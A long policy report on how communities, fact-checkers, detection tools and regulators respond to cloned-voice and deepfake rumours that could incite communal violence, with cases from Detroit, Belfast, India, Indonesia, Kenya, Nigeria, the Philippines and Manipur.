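The warning about violence has less support so far, because no known case links a proven voice clone to a death. But it included no rate or date, so it is hard to call wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that cloned messages caused five outbreaks a year for three years, and that each outbreak had a 1 in 100 chance of becoming mass violence. The chance of no mass violence in that time would still be 86%. At half an outbreak a year, it would be about 98%. Three years without mass violence are almost equally likely in both cases, so they are very weak evidence about the risk of it.

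The absence of smaller outbreaks is stronger evidence. Five a year would have produced about 15 by now, and if investigators recognised every clone, they would almost certainly have found some. But if they recognised only one in ten, because most such messages circulate in private groups and nobody analyses the audio, there would be about a one in five chance that they had found none. The record is therefore good evidence that killings do not often follow well-publicised clones of national figures, but much weaker evidence about clones of village chiefs and clerics.

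## Early warning and local rumour checking

A fake message in a village chief's name is unlikely to reach a national fact-checker before a crowd forms. If anyone corrects it in time, it will probably be someone nearby who knows the chief or can reach him. People in several countries have organised this kind of checking, mostly by telephone and long before voice cloning. They kept better records of their methods than of any violence they prevented.

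### Rumour lines in American cities

By 1967, Detroit was running an "Early Warning System" for riots, according to Pimentel's *Det(riot)ers* (2020). The system used 12 indicators, such as crime and truancy, along with reports from residents and field workers, to identify areas where violence was likely. The city also had "listening posts" in black neighbourhoods and a summer task force whose duties included dispelling rumours. In July 1967 a police raid on an illegal bar set off a riot in which 43 people died. While preparing to testify to a federal inquiry, the mayor, Jerome Cavanagh, underlined the task force's duty to "dispel rumors" and wrote beneath it, "machinery required for this".

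Detroit opened a telephone line for checking rumours on 11 March 1968. It copied the idea from Chicago's "Rumor Central", which Webb, writing for an association of city managers, described at the time as a model for other cities. Staff of Detroit's race relations commission answered the phones in office hours, and police detectives took over at night and at weekends. The staff logged each call, consulted maps and files, and rang the caller back. Questions about current events often got an immediate answer. On the afternoon after the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968, a man reported fires on 12th Street and learned in the same call that there were none. When callers predicted a riot, staff read out a statement that no facts supported the rumour and that repeating it would do no good.

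In some cities, people went out to check rumours in person. When a caller in Seattle reported a gang of young black men with clubs on a street corner, the city's centre found a junior baseball team waiting for a bus, according to TIME. In Los Angeles, volunteers independent of the city government went to crime scenes, protests and disputes.

The best evidence that these lines prevented violence comes from Detroit, and it is weak. The city's rumour centre handled 4,294 calls in the four days from King's assassination, and Pimentel reports that Detroit avoided a riot while other cities had them. Local newspapers gave the centre some of the credit. But Detroit also had a curfew, and Chicago, whose rumour line was older and better known, needed federal troops to restore order. At least 97 American cities had tried rumour centres by 1975. A survey of major cities for the Justice Department in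 1970 did not measure whether the centres worked, but its author "intuitively concluded" that they were probably worthwhile.

Use of the Detroit line fell quickly. It received an average of 1.3 calls a day from August to December 1968, and by 1974 only three to five a week, most of them from cranks. One reason was that the city's two main newspapers resumed printing in August 1968 after a 267-day strike, so people had another way to check what they heard. Another was that police answered the phones for about three-quarters of the week, and callers complained that they were abrupt. In quiet periods many calls expressed white residents' fears, such as a story that black militants planned to kill white children. The Los Angeles centre closed in 1973 for a better reason. One of its founders said in an interview quoted by CityLab that the media were hiring more black journalists and government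 departments were setting up their own community relations sections.

### Contacts across the divide in Belfast and India

In the late 1990s, community workers and former combatants began carrying mobile phones in Belfast's "interface" areas, where Protestant and Catholic districts meet. The people on both ends of a call usually knew each other, whereas an American caller had to trust a stranger. By the time of *Working Relationships*, an evaluation of these networks, Northern Ireland had nine, five of which operated only in summer.

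A phone holder who heard that a crowd was gathering could call a counterpart on the other side of the interface, local politicians or the police. According to CAIN, an archive on the Northern Ireland conflict, one call was sometimes enough, but at other times somebody had to go there in person. The phone holders used the network to dispel rumours, calm fears and stop trouble from starting. Community Relations Council material describes groups elsewhere in the city doing the same, alongside projects to keep teenagers away from the interfaces and out of what local people called "recreational rioting".

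These networks could probably respond faster than any other practice described here, since a call between two people who trust each other takes minutes. Involving former combatants must also have helped, because young men looking for a fight were more likely to listen to them than to a council official. But the evidence that the networks prevented violence comes mainly from people who took part. *From Terrorists to Peacekeepers*, which draws on interviews in Belfast, argues that the networks prevented violence and encouraged other militant groups to move away from it. The interviewees had reason to think well of their work, and the peace process was reducing violence in the same years. The networks have since grown to include former prisoners' groups from both the republican and loyalist sides.

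Stronger evidence that contact between communities reduces rioting comes from India. Varshney compared three pairs of cities: Aligarh with Calicut, Hyderabad with Lucknow, and Ahmedabad with Surat. The two cities in each pair had similar proportions of Muslims, but one had a long record of riots and the other was mostly peaceful. In Calicut, about 83% of the Hindus and Muslims he surveyed said they often ate together on social occasions, compared with 54% in Aligarh. About 90% of families in Calicut said their children played with children of the other religion, compared with 42% in Aligarh. Varshney found that this everyday contact helped, but that shared organisations, such as unions and business associations, withstood a crisis better.

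Aligarh and Calicut also treated rumours differently. During riots in Aligarh around the end of 1990, local Hindi newspapers printed a false story that staff at the Muslim university's hospital were killing Hindu patients. Many readers believed it, and more killings followed. In Calicut, politicians from all the main parties joined a city-wide peace committee, which passed information to officials and gave angry people a place to speak. Residents formed smaller committees in their neighbourhoods.

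Six cities are a small sample. Riots also destroy friendships and business partnerships, so the lack of contact in Aligarh may be partly a result of its violence. A comparison within Surat helps check this. When the city had a serious riot in December 1992, nearly all the killing happened in its new shanty towns, where migrant workers had few organisations in common. The old city, where Hindus and Muslims had done business together for generations, stayed largely calm, although it had the same police force and faced the same national tension.

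The experience of Bhiwandi, a textile town near Mumbai, suggests that officials can create such ties on purpose. The town had deadly riots in 1970 and 1984. From 1988 a police officer, Suresh Khopade, set up neighbourhood committees with equal numbers of Hindu and Muslim members, who met regularly with local policemen. Members could therefore check a rumour with someone they already knew from the other community. In December 1992 and January 1993 about 900 people died in riots in Mumbai, but Bhiwandi stayed peaceful. Activists and retired police officers then set up similar committees in Mumbai.

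This is a better comparison than Detroit and Chicago, because Bhiwandi had a worse history than many places that rioted. But it is only one town, and its police were unusually committed to keeping the peace, which may have deterred rioters even without the committees. The committees also did not end all violence there. In July 2006, a dispute over a new police station led to the deaths of two protesters and two constables.

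### Checking by text message in Ambon and the Tana Delta

On 10 September 2011 a Muslim motorcycle-taxi driver died in Ambon, the Indonesian city where the war in Maluku had begun in 1999. The police said he had crashed, but a rumour spread by text message that Christians had murdered him. After his funeral the next day, crowds fought in the streets, killing at least seven people and driving thousands from their homes.

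A group of Christians and Muslims who called themselves the Peace Provocateurs tried to stop the rumours. Its organisers included Jacky Manuputty, a Protestant minister, and Abidin Wakano, a Muslim academic. When a message claimed that a church or mosque was on fire, a member who lived nearby went to look and took a photograph, which the others shared by text message and social media. If someone was close enough, this could take less than an hour. Members on both sides of the city could vouch for the picture to their own neighbours.

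The violence did not become another war, although the first war had also started with a minor incident. Al Qurtuby's *Christianity and Militancy in Eastern Indonesia* traces that war to a quarrel between a Christian driver and a Muslim passenger. The Peace Provocateurs may have saved lives, but there is no similar city without such a group for comparison, and much else had changed by 2011. The government sent police reinforcements, many residents dreaded a return to the fighting, and Al Qurtuby argues that religion was no longer the main motive for those who rioted in Maluku in 2010 and 2011.

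In Kenya, the Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation that works to prevent mass atrocities, set up a permanent rumour-checking service. Massacres between the Orma and Pokomo peoples had thrown the Tana Delta into chaos in 2012 and 2013. The Sentinel Project's *Una Hakika?* (2015) identifies rumours as a major contributor and finds that some people seem to have spread false ones deliberately. One rumour described a Pokomo man who posed as a health worker and injected Orma children with poison. The organisation launched the service, called Una Hakika (Swahili for "Are you sure?"), in January 2014. DW reported that the organisation's survey had found that 81% of respondents owned a mobile phone.

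Residents reported rumours by free text message, by phone or through a volunteer. Staff used software built for the project to decide which rumours were most urgent. They then consulted community and religious leaders, the police, local officials, other aid groups and the media, according to The Communication Initiative. A project worker told First Draft that the team wanted more than one source before it ruled on a rumour. It sent the answer to the person who had reported the rumour and to the affected communities, usually through the same channel as the report. The team aimed to do this "as quickly as possible", but its speed must have depended on whether it had a trusted contact in the right village.

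The Sentinel Project's *Una Hakika Phase 1 Results* (2015) reports 369 investigations and interventions in under two years, or at least one every two days. The project trained 200 volunteers and had 1,591 subscribers, about one in 15 adult mobile phone users in the area. These figures show that people used the service, but not that it prevented attacks. The organisation's own review of successes and failures lists continued violence as well as high levels of trust. The threat was also changing, as worries about fighting between neighbours gave way to worries about the militant group al-Shabaab.

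Later projects have kept parts of the idea. A project to counter hate speech and incitement before Kenya's 2022 elections received $1 million from the UN's Peacebuilding Fund and $568,000 from the German government, according to UNDP's *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (2023). Sentinel Project (2024) announced a scheme, funded by New Zealand, to teach young people in the Tana Delta to counter inflammatory falsehoods. Teaching people to doubt rumours is cheaper than checking each one, but it does not give frightened residents anyone to call. In Creating Hope in Conflict's *Learnings from the Sentinel Project*, a funder of such work says the field still needs, among other things, sound evaluation of its effects.

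### Trials of corrections

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of these accounts, which is that nobody knows what would have happened without the checkers. *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2024) reports the most relevant trial, which tested whether correcting a rumour reduces support for mob attacks on minorities. In late 2022 the research teams interviewed 1,500 people in Punjab, Pakistan, and 1,800 Hindus in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh.

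Each participant listened through headphones to three invented news reports, based on real incidents, in which a rumour spread and a mob attacked the accused. In India, the rumours were that a Muslim man had abducted a Hindu woman to convert her, that a man had transported cow meat, and that Muslims were deliberately spreading COVID-19. In Pakistan, they were about online blasphemy, burning the Quran and tearing down religious posters. In randomly selected reports, the newsreader added that journalists from several channels had investigated the rumour and found it baseless.

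The correction lowered support for the attacks by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan. It also made people more willing to see the mob punished, even though in India the attackers came from the participants' own community. The correction worked about as well on people who distrusted the minority, though Badrinathan and colleagues had expected it to have less effect on them.

The cow-meat story was an exception. Participants who heard the correction were less likely to believe the rumour but just as likely to support the attack. Cow protection is closely tied to party politics in northern India, and some people may have approved of punishing a Muslim man whether or not the rumour was true. Exposing a fake might also fail to calm a crowd that believes its target is guilty of many other things. Syrian gunmen may have seen the Druze this way after Marwan Kiwan denied making the recording.

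The trial also showed some participants a real message in which Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, or Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, told people not to take the law into their own hands. Khan's message reduced support for the attack, but Modi's did not, although Modi was far more popular with Indian participants than Khan was with Pakistani ones. Badrinathan and colleagues suggest that Modi's supporters may have thought he did not mean it. If so, a leader who has spent years attacking a minority cannot easily calm his followers with a single appeal.

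News that the police had arrested the attackers had little consistent effect on support for the mob. It reduced support among Indian participants, but only those who had not also heard the correction. This does not contradict Horowitz's view that policing deters riots, because the trial measured approval of a past attack, not willingness to join one that might end in arrest.

The trial's main limitation as evidence about cloned recordings is timing. The newsreader in the Indian version said that reporters had spent a month interviewing police, witnesses and neighbours, which no one could do within two hours of a clip appearing. Participants also heard the correction after the attack had taken place, answered immediately afterwards, and had no chance to attack or protect anyone. The trial shows that people care whether a rumour is true, but it did not test whether a quick denial can stop a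 crowd.

Another experiment suggests that a correction need not be so thorough. *I Don't Think That's True, Bro!* tested corrections from other users on 5,100 people in India, because only members of a chat can correct each other on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. The corrections substantially reduced belief in false claims, including claims tied to religious or other group identity. Whether anyone objected mattered more than how well they supported the objection. In Britain, other users' short corrections of COVID-19 falsehoods had smaller effects, lowering belief and sharing by 1% to 8%.

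Corrections may also affect mainly people who are undecided. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) reports that corrections lowered support for partisan violence, with the largest effect from charts that showed individual data points as well as the average. The share of people who opposed all such violence did not grow, but people who had expressed some support for it expressed less. Small shifts like these would do little to stop a committed group of gunmen, but they could matter in Granovetter's model of riots, where a crowd may stop growing if a few people become slightly more reluctant to join.

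### Internet shutdowns

Governments can also try to stop a rumour by cutting off the network that carries it. India does this more than any other country. In 2023, fighting broke out between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo communities in the north-eastern state of Manipur. The state government shut down the internet, saying it wanted to curb rumours and quell the violence, TIME reported. The suspension lasted more than 200 days, according to The Wire (2026). The authorities ordered 36 shutdowns there in 2023, 11 in 2024, one in 2025 and two in early 2026.

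Internet shutdowns have spread beyond Manipur. In January 2026 the government of Assam cut off mobile internet in some districts for two days after a road accident led to communal clashes. A second suspension there began in April and lasted at least four days, according to the Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Assam, India* (2026).

The officials' argument for shutdowns is reasonable on its face. A shutdown stops a false message from spreading even before anyone knows it is false, and a district official can order one within hours. Atcha (2020) argues, from a comparison of countries and a study of India, that the internet makes ethnic riots more likely. In Germany, the link between hostile Facebook posts and attacks on refugees disappeared when the service failed. But the German outages were accidents, and most were short. When the government cuts off the internet during a riot, people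 may well assume that something terrible is happening.

The direct evidence, however, links deliberate shutdowns to more violence. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, used daily records of thousands of protests across India in 2016, and the place, date and length of each shutdown. He found that shutdowns were associated with increases in violent protest much more than in peaceful protest. He writes in ThePrint's *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir* that each further day of protest during a blackout brought more violence than it usually would with the internet on. His explanation is that peaceful protest needs careful coordination, which a shutdown disrupts, while throwing stones and burning shops need much less.

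Officials order shutdowns when they expect trouble, so shutdowns may also look more harmful than they are. Daily data reduce this problem but cannot remove it, because officials may know things about the next day that no dataset records. However, safety is not their only concern. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that Indian shutdowns tend to follow violence by the government's opponents and to target areas where the ruling party has less support. Rydzak's figures therefore do not prove that shutdowns cause violence, but they also do not support the claim that shutdowns prevent it.

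A shutdown also makes a faked message harder to deny, because the impersonated leader cannot post a video and a relative in another town cannot send word that the village is quiet. An adviser at the rights group Access Now told Logically Facts, for its report *Manipur Violence*, that the resulting lack of information makes it harder to check facts. During the violence in Suwayda in July 2025, when communications were down, false claims about Druze atrocities still reached tribal fighters outside the province, while people inside had trouble answering them.

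### Strength of evidence and speed

The practices with the best evidence are not the fastest. The table ranks them by type of evidence, strongest first.

| Practice | Best evidence | What it suggests | Could it answer a recording within hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections by journalists or other users | Randomised trials | Less belief in rumours; less support for attacks on minorities, with exceptions | Other users could; a full investigation could not |
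| Internet shutdowns | Statistical comparison of days and places | More violent protest, though cause is uncertain | Slows the recording but also blocks the denial |
| Shared organisations and neighbourhood committees in India | Comparison of cities; one town with a violent past | Fewer riots | Yes, if members meet often and have each other's numbers |
| Peace Provocateurs, Ambon | Participants' accounts; comparison with 1999 | Possibly less escalation | Yes for claims about places; harder for a voice |
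| Belfast phone networks | Participants' accounts | Calmer interfaces | Yes, often within minutes |
| Una Hakika | The organisation's records and surveys | High use and trust; violence continued | Probably, where a volunteer lives nearby |
| American rumour lines | Call records; opposite outcomes in Detroit and Chicago | No clear effect | Only if staff could reach the supposed speaker |

Most of these checkers dealt with claims about events, which they could check in person. A volunteer could photograph a church that was not on fire, and a Seattle official could walk up to a baseball team. A recording of a cleric's private conversation can't be checked this way. The checker has to reach the cleric, or someone who was with him, and then persuade people who already distrust the cleric. A denial that comes only from the cleric's own side may achieve little, as happened with Kiwan's.

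The Belfast and Bhiwandi arrangements are the best suited to that task. If a recording seems to show a Catholic priest threatening Protestants, a Protestant phone holder can ring a Catholic counterpart, who can ring the priest, and then tell his own neighbours what he learned. The neighbours hear the correction from a member of their own community, which neither a rumour line nor a fact-checker can offer. A false instruction from a chief to his followers takes fewer steps to correct, because they need only hear from the chief himself or from people they know to be close to him.

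Voice cloning makes checking a rumour by phone less reliable. In 1998 a phone holder who recognised a voice could be fairly sure who was speaking. A forger could now imitate the counterpart as well as the priest, so members of a network would do better to ring a number they already have than to trust an incoming call, and to meet in person when they can. These networks also take months or years to build, and Khopade had more than four years before his was tested in Bhiwandi. They are harder to use at night, and the gunmen in Jaramana reached the checkpoint at 2 a.m., when few people are awake to answer a phone.

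## Detecting fakes, proving authenticity and regulating cloning

Software meant to detect synthetic speech could let people check a recording without reaching the supposed speaker, and some tools return a result in seconds. The software works much better on clean English recordings than on the clips that typically circulate before a riot, and even a correct result may not establish who was speaking.

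### How detectors work and why they weaken

Developers train a detector on a large collection of recordings labelled real or fake. An audio detector turns each clip into numbers that describe how its sound changes over time, often using a larger model already trained on human speech. The detector then learns which patterns are more common in the fakes, such as faint traces left by the step that turns the generating model's output into sound. Video detectors look for similar traces in the picture, mostly around the face, and for lips that do not match the words. The detector gives each new clip a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a clip counts as fake.

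Messaging apps shrink audio files by discarding detail that people barely hear. Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR Challenge 2026*, explain that this can remove the high-frequency signs of synthesis, while echo and background sound can cover others. Such processing also adds distortions that a detector may mistake for signs of a fake.

Most training collections are mostly in English and a few other major languages, so a detector may learn features of those languages instead of features of fakes. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, generated speech in 66 languages and ran 11 publicly available detectors on it. One detector caught almost every fake in Chechen and almost none in Catalan. In Swahili, the share of fakes caught ranged from 0.2% to 99.6%, depending on the detector. AASIST3, which caught 99.6%, had an error rate of about 41% on other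 collections that included real speech, so it probably flags many genuine recordings too. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) also found that detectors trained mainly on English did poorly on South-East Asian languages.

### Test results from 2024 to 2026

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of detectors on real cases. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Its main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUC of freely available detectors was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on the older collections their developers had used to test them. One audio detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.43.

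Commercial detectors did better. The best audio detector was right 89% of the time and the best video detector 78%. The audio figure is probably too high, because the labels partly depended on the kind of product being tested. When the team could not trace a clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible faults and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained the free audio detectors on part of the new collection, accuracy was about 7% lower on speech in other languages than on English, and about 8% lower on clips with background noise.

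Detectors have improved since then, at least in competitions. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on speech in 96 languages with added noise, compression and re-recording. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report that their own firm came first in an independent ranking run by the company Podonos.

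| Test | Material | Best result | Weaker comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, 2025 | Audio that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024 | 89% correct | Best free detector: AUC of 0.58 |
| Luong and colleagues, May 2026 | Compressed and noisy speech in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese | 5.1% error | Older free detector: 42.6% error |
| Xie and colleagues, August 2026 | Degraded speech in 96 languages | 90.7 out of 100 | Organisers' best system: 76.7 |
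| Podonos ranking, October 2026 | Clean English clips of about five seconds | 99.93% correct | Nine of 11 free detectors: 48–63% correct |

The rows use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. The number of systems scoring above 95% in the Podonos ranking rose from two in May to 13 in October. But vendors now run their own detectors on the clips, and each sees its score before deciding whether to publish it. Podonos has prepared telephone-quality versions of the same clips but has not released results for them. A voice note forwarded several times probably resembles those versions more than the clean ones.

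One vendor result seems to contradict the findings on language, but it comes from a collection with no genuine speech. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports that the winning detector caught 741,577 of 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, but a program that called everything fake would have caught them all.

Detection tools can perform worse outside controlled tests. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) summarises a Brazilian study of at least 40 viral AI-made political videos and images from the first half of 2026. Detection tools frequently failed to identify them. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that one video detector scored around 99% on controlled collections but about 80% on videos gathered from the internet.

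False alarms matter as much as missed fakes. Suppose a mediator receives 100 alarming recordings, ten of them fake, and uses a detector that correctly classifies 90% of both the fake and the genuine ones. It will flag nine fakes and nine genuine recordings, so half of its warnings will be wrong. If the mediator repeats them all, he will wrongly accuse nine people of lying.

### The video of Ahmad Gumi

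On 21 August 2026 a Facebook page posted a video in which Ahmad Gumi, a prominent Islamic scholar in Kaduna, northern Nigeria, seemed to threaten the country with chaos if anything happened to the bandits, armed gangs active in the region. Within a week people had shared it 3,700 times, and one commenter asked why Gumi was still free. If people elsewhere in Nigeria thought he was speaking for northern Muslims, the video was a false provocation in a cleric's name.

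Dubawa's *Video of Gumi threatening to “turn Nigeria upside down,” manipulated* (2026) describes how fact-checkers examined the clip. They first watched it and found that it combined material from several sources, including still photographs. They saw no obvious joins in the speaker's face, but the picture was too poor to rule out manipulation. They also searched for the supposed statement and found no credible news report of it.

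They then ran the clip through three detectors. Hive gave the pictures a 0.8% likelihood of being AI-generated and the speech 97.9%. Zhuque gave the clip 18.55% and classed it as unlikely to be AI-generated. VigilAI put the chance of a deepfake at 85%. The results disagree partly because the tools measure different things. If a forger lays cloned speech over real footage, a tool that mostly analyses pictures will pass the clip. Dubawa interpreted the results this way. Hive's high score for the speech is also stronger evidence than a low score would have been, because in the Podonos ranking Hive missed 30.5% of fakes but wrongly flagged only 2.4% of real recordings, though that test used clean clips.

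Finally, the fact-checkers phoned Gumi, who dismissed the video and pointed out that he had served in the army and trained as a doctor. His denial alone would not have settled the matter, since he might also have denied a real threat. But together with the absence of any original report and the score for the speech, it makes a fairly strong case.

The phone call needed no special technology and was probably the quickest step. Anyone with Gumi's number could have called him on the first day, but Dubawa's article came out at least a week after the post. Dubawa mentions no violence.

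### Expert services

Fact-checkers who get conflicting scores from detection tools can ask specialists. In March 2023 the human rights organisation WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. It has since handled material from India, Sudan, Ukraine, Georgia and several other countries. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* lists content that could contribute to violence among the harms the force is meant to limit. About 40 experts analysed dozens of clips in the force's pilot, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's guide *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*. Four of the six cases they studied in depth were audio.

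*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), written by two WITNESS staff members, describes a leaked call from Georgia in which an Orthodox cleric, Archimandrite Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for protesters. Fact-checkers asked whether AI had made the recording and whether he was the person speaking. A detector can help with the first question only. If it finds no trace of AI, the speaker may still be a mimic, so experts have to compare the voice with genuine samples. These are scarce for people who seldom appear in public. A village elder with no recordings online may be harder to clone, but the lack of samples will also make it harder for him to prove that a recording is not of him.

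In other cases, detection failed for ordinary reasons. An audio file attributed to the former Bolivian president Evo Morales was a recording of the leaked clip played on another device. Experts examining speech in Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish warned that the tools had not been trained on those varieties, and some of the experts did not understand the language well enough to spot the tools' mistakes. People also corrected the software. One detector flagged a genuine Georgian video that was evidence against protesters, because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it.

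India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit opened in March 2024, just before the national election. Anyone can send it a suspicious audio or video file through WhatsApp. According to its head in *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024), staff run the file through several detectors and refer it to outside experts if at least three indicate AI manipulation. They then publish a report and send it to the person who submitted the file. The unit reviewed hundreds of files in its first months, and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs banned several users after the unit reported them.

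The three-tool rule saves the experts' time, but it could keep the hardest cases from reaching them. Only two of Dubawa's three detectors flagged the Gumi video, so under this rule it would have reached an expert only if a fourth tool had flagged it. Detectors trained on similar data may also miss the same fakes.

Neither Raina nor Wojciak and anlen state how long an analysis takes, which is what a local leader would most need to know. Both procedures involve several people and a written explanation, so days seem more likely than hours. WITNESS is trying to bring analysts closer to local cases. In September 2026 it set up its first regional force, in Brazil, according to its *News and Events* page.

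The Philippine government has prioritised speed. It bought 500 licences for a Singaporean company's detector for 2 million pesos so that community groups could check suspicious content themselves. An official quoted in Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool* promised a result within 30 seconds. It is unclear whether the detector will be accurate on a noisy voice note in a regional language.

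### The faked order from President Marcos

The best-measured delay between the release of a leader's cloned voice and the denial also comes from the Philippines. In April 2024 a YouTube video showed still pictures of ships in the South China Sea while a voice like that of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. seemed to direct the armed forces to act against China. The false instruction came during joint exercises with the United States and a tense dispute over the sea.

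YouTube no longer shows the video or the channel, so *Voice-Cloning as Crisis Threat*, a master's dissertation (Zagrusvon, 2025), uses third-party records of the channel's traffic to estimate when the video was posted. These suggest that it went up between 8 p.m. on 19 April and 8 p.m. on 20 April. The presidential communications office posted its first warning on Facebook at 8.31 p.m. on 23 April, about 72 to 96 hours later.

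The delay seems to have been roughly three days, although its starting point is inferred. The fact-checking organisation VERA Files found a copy on TikTok dated 20 April, so the delay was more than 68 hours even if the YouTube estimate is wrong. When officials first learned of the video is less clear, so the records do not show how much of the delay was spent investigating and how much passed before anyone noticed.

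The Manila Bulletin carried the correction about two hours after the office issued it, and the broadcaster GMA did so an hour after that. Zagrusvon found no public sign that any platform had labelled the video as manipulated before then. By 25 April the original channel was gone, but another account with the same name had reposted the video.

Nobody acted on the fake Marcos order. Soldiers receive orders through a chain of command, so they do not need a public denial to know that a YouTube video is not a real order. A crowd has no such check, and a denial three days after the Syrian recording of April 2025 went viral would have come after the attack on Jaramana. Marcos also had a press office, a national police force and the country's broadcasters to repeat his denial, resources that a cleric or village chief lacks.

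### Provenance records and watermarks

Provenance records are meant to supply evidence that a file is authentic, whereas detectors look for signs of forgery. A camera, phone or editing program that supports these records signs them cryptographically, so if someone alters the file without signing it again, the record no longer matches. The main standard in use is Content Credentials.

A valid provenance record is strong evidence of a file's origin, but not of whether its words are true. A missing record proves nothing, because most phones do not create one, many apps strip the data when someone shares a file, and a recording of a loudspeaker starts without any. Wojciak and anlen conclude that adoption of these records is still far from wide or consistent. Records could also expose the person who filmed an abuse. WITNESS supports stronger rules on provenance in California and New York, but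 wants them to protect activists and journalists from being identified.

A watermark is a faint signal that a generator builds into the sound or picture itself, so it can survive some changes that would strip attached data. The company that made the generator can then test a file for its own mark. Finding the mark is good evidence that AI produced at least part of the recording, but failing to find it shows only that this company's mark was never there or has been lost. The clip may come from another company's generator, a free model that adds no mark, or a human impressionist. A crowd that hears "no watermark found" could easily assume the recording is real.

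The marks would help most if genuine statements also carried them. A religious council could sign every recording it publishes, so that followers could distrust anything unsigned. But villagers who receive voice notes from relatives will rarely check for a signature, and many fakes are presented as leaked private conversations, which would never have been signed even if they were real.

### Consent checks and the law

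Companies can also prevent some clones from being made by having the owner of the voice read out a particular sentence and comparing the recording with the sample the user supplied. This is a stronger consent check than having the user tick a box. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that most of the companies it assessed had inadequate safeguards. Bans like those at ElevenLabs usually come after a fake has circulated, though they may stop the same person from making another.

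China's rules on "deep synthesis" have made consent a legal duty since January 2023, requiring services that edit faces or voices to prompt users to inform the person concerned and obtain separate consent. Since 1 September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with both a notice that people can see or hear and data hidden in the file. Platforms must check for the hidden data and flag content they suspect is synthetic.

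In the European Union, the AI Act's rules on synthetic media began to apply on 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI generators must mark synthetic audio, images and video so that software can recognise them, though an amendment gave generators already on the market a few more months to comply. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it, but the duty does not cover personal, non-professional use, so it may not apply to someone who fakes a cleric's voice at home. The EU's newest ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, but not faked threats or calls to arms.

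India's deadline for removing unlawful material could be the rule that matters most on the day a fake spreads. Since 20 February 2026, its amended rules have required online platforms to remove such material within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36. The rules also require clear labels on synthetic content, including a spoken notice at the start of audio. The three-hour deadline is short enough to slow a fake on a public platform, but it does little about copies already on people's phones or in encrypted chats. Someone must also notice the fake, and a court or the government must order its removal, before the deadline applies.

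A three-hour deadline also gives a platform little time to check whether officials are right, which matters because officials may be judging material that criticises their own side, as happened in Ujjain.

These labelling duties are unlikely to deter somebody who wants a riot and is prepared to break more serious laws. They may work better on people who pass a fake along, some of whom would hesitate if they saw a label. Where police can identify the forger, as in Baltimore, a prosecution may discourage others, but it comes months too late to help the people in the recording.

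### The recordings from Manipur

The liar's dividend is hardest to judge when a recording may have been genuine. In Manipur, violence between the Meitei and Kuki-Zo has killed more than 200 people. According to Outlook India's *Supreme Court*, audio recordings leaked in August 2024 allegedly implicated N. Biren Singh, then the state's chief minister, in the violence. The Wire published them that September. A Kuki human rights trust asked India's Supreme Court to order an investigation, and a private laboratory, Truth Labs, reported a 93% match with Singh's voice. Singh resigned in February 2025.

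On 3 November 2025 the National Forensic Sciences University told the court that the clips had been tampered with and were unfit for voice comparison. It did not determine whether the voice was Singh's. Nor does tampering show that the clips were made with AI, since cutting a genuine recording, for example to hide who recorded it, is also tampering.

The judges then learned that the laboratory had received only selected clips from a recording of about 48 minutes. They were "a little disturbed" by this, The Tribune reported. In January 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) gave the university six weeks to establish whether anyone had edited the clips and whether the same person was speaking in the disputed and acknowledged recordings. The central government later cited a new forensic report of multiple alterations and asked the court to dismiss the case, according to NDTV's *Forensic Report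 Shows Biren Singh Tapes Were Manipulated*. The judges gave both sides time to study the report.

It is still not established whether the recordings are genuine. If they are, doubt about them has held up an investigation into a mass killing for two years. If somebody fabricated them, Singh has been falsely accused for those two years, and many Kuki-Zo people have had a false reason to believe that their own government organised attacks on them. Meanwhile, both communities have been able to believe whichever version fits what they already thought.

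Wojciak and anlen report that experts find it much harder to show that a recording is genuine than to expose a fake. Experts have sometimes succeeded, as when a Spanish linguist recognised Evo Morales's speech rhythms and grammar in a disputed recording. But that took plenty of authentic speech for comparison and an expert who knew the language.

### What a local leader can use in the first hours

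A leader whose voice is faked in a forwarded voice note threatening his neighbours has perhaps a few hours to respond. His most useful response is to deny it in person to people both sides know, through contacts like those that phone holders in Belfast kept. He can also give details that others can check, such as where he was at the time of the supposed conversation and who was with him.

Meanwhile, someone else should find the earliest copy of the clip and save it with the account name and posting time. The earliest copy has usually lost the least detail, so detectors and experts will do better with it, and the account may lead to the forger. Fact-checkers and the platform can start from the same file.

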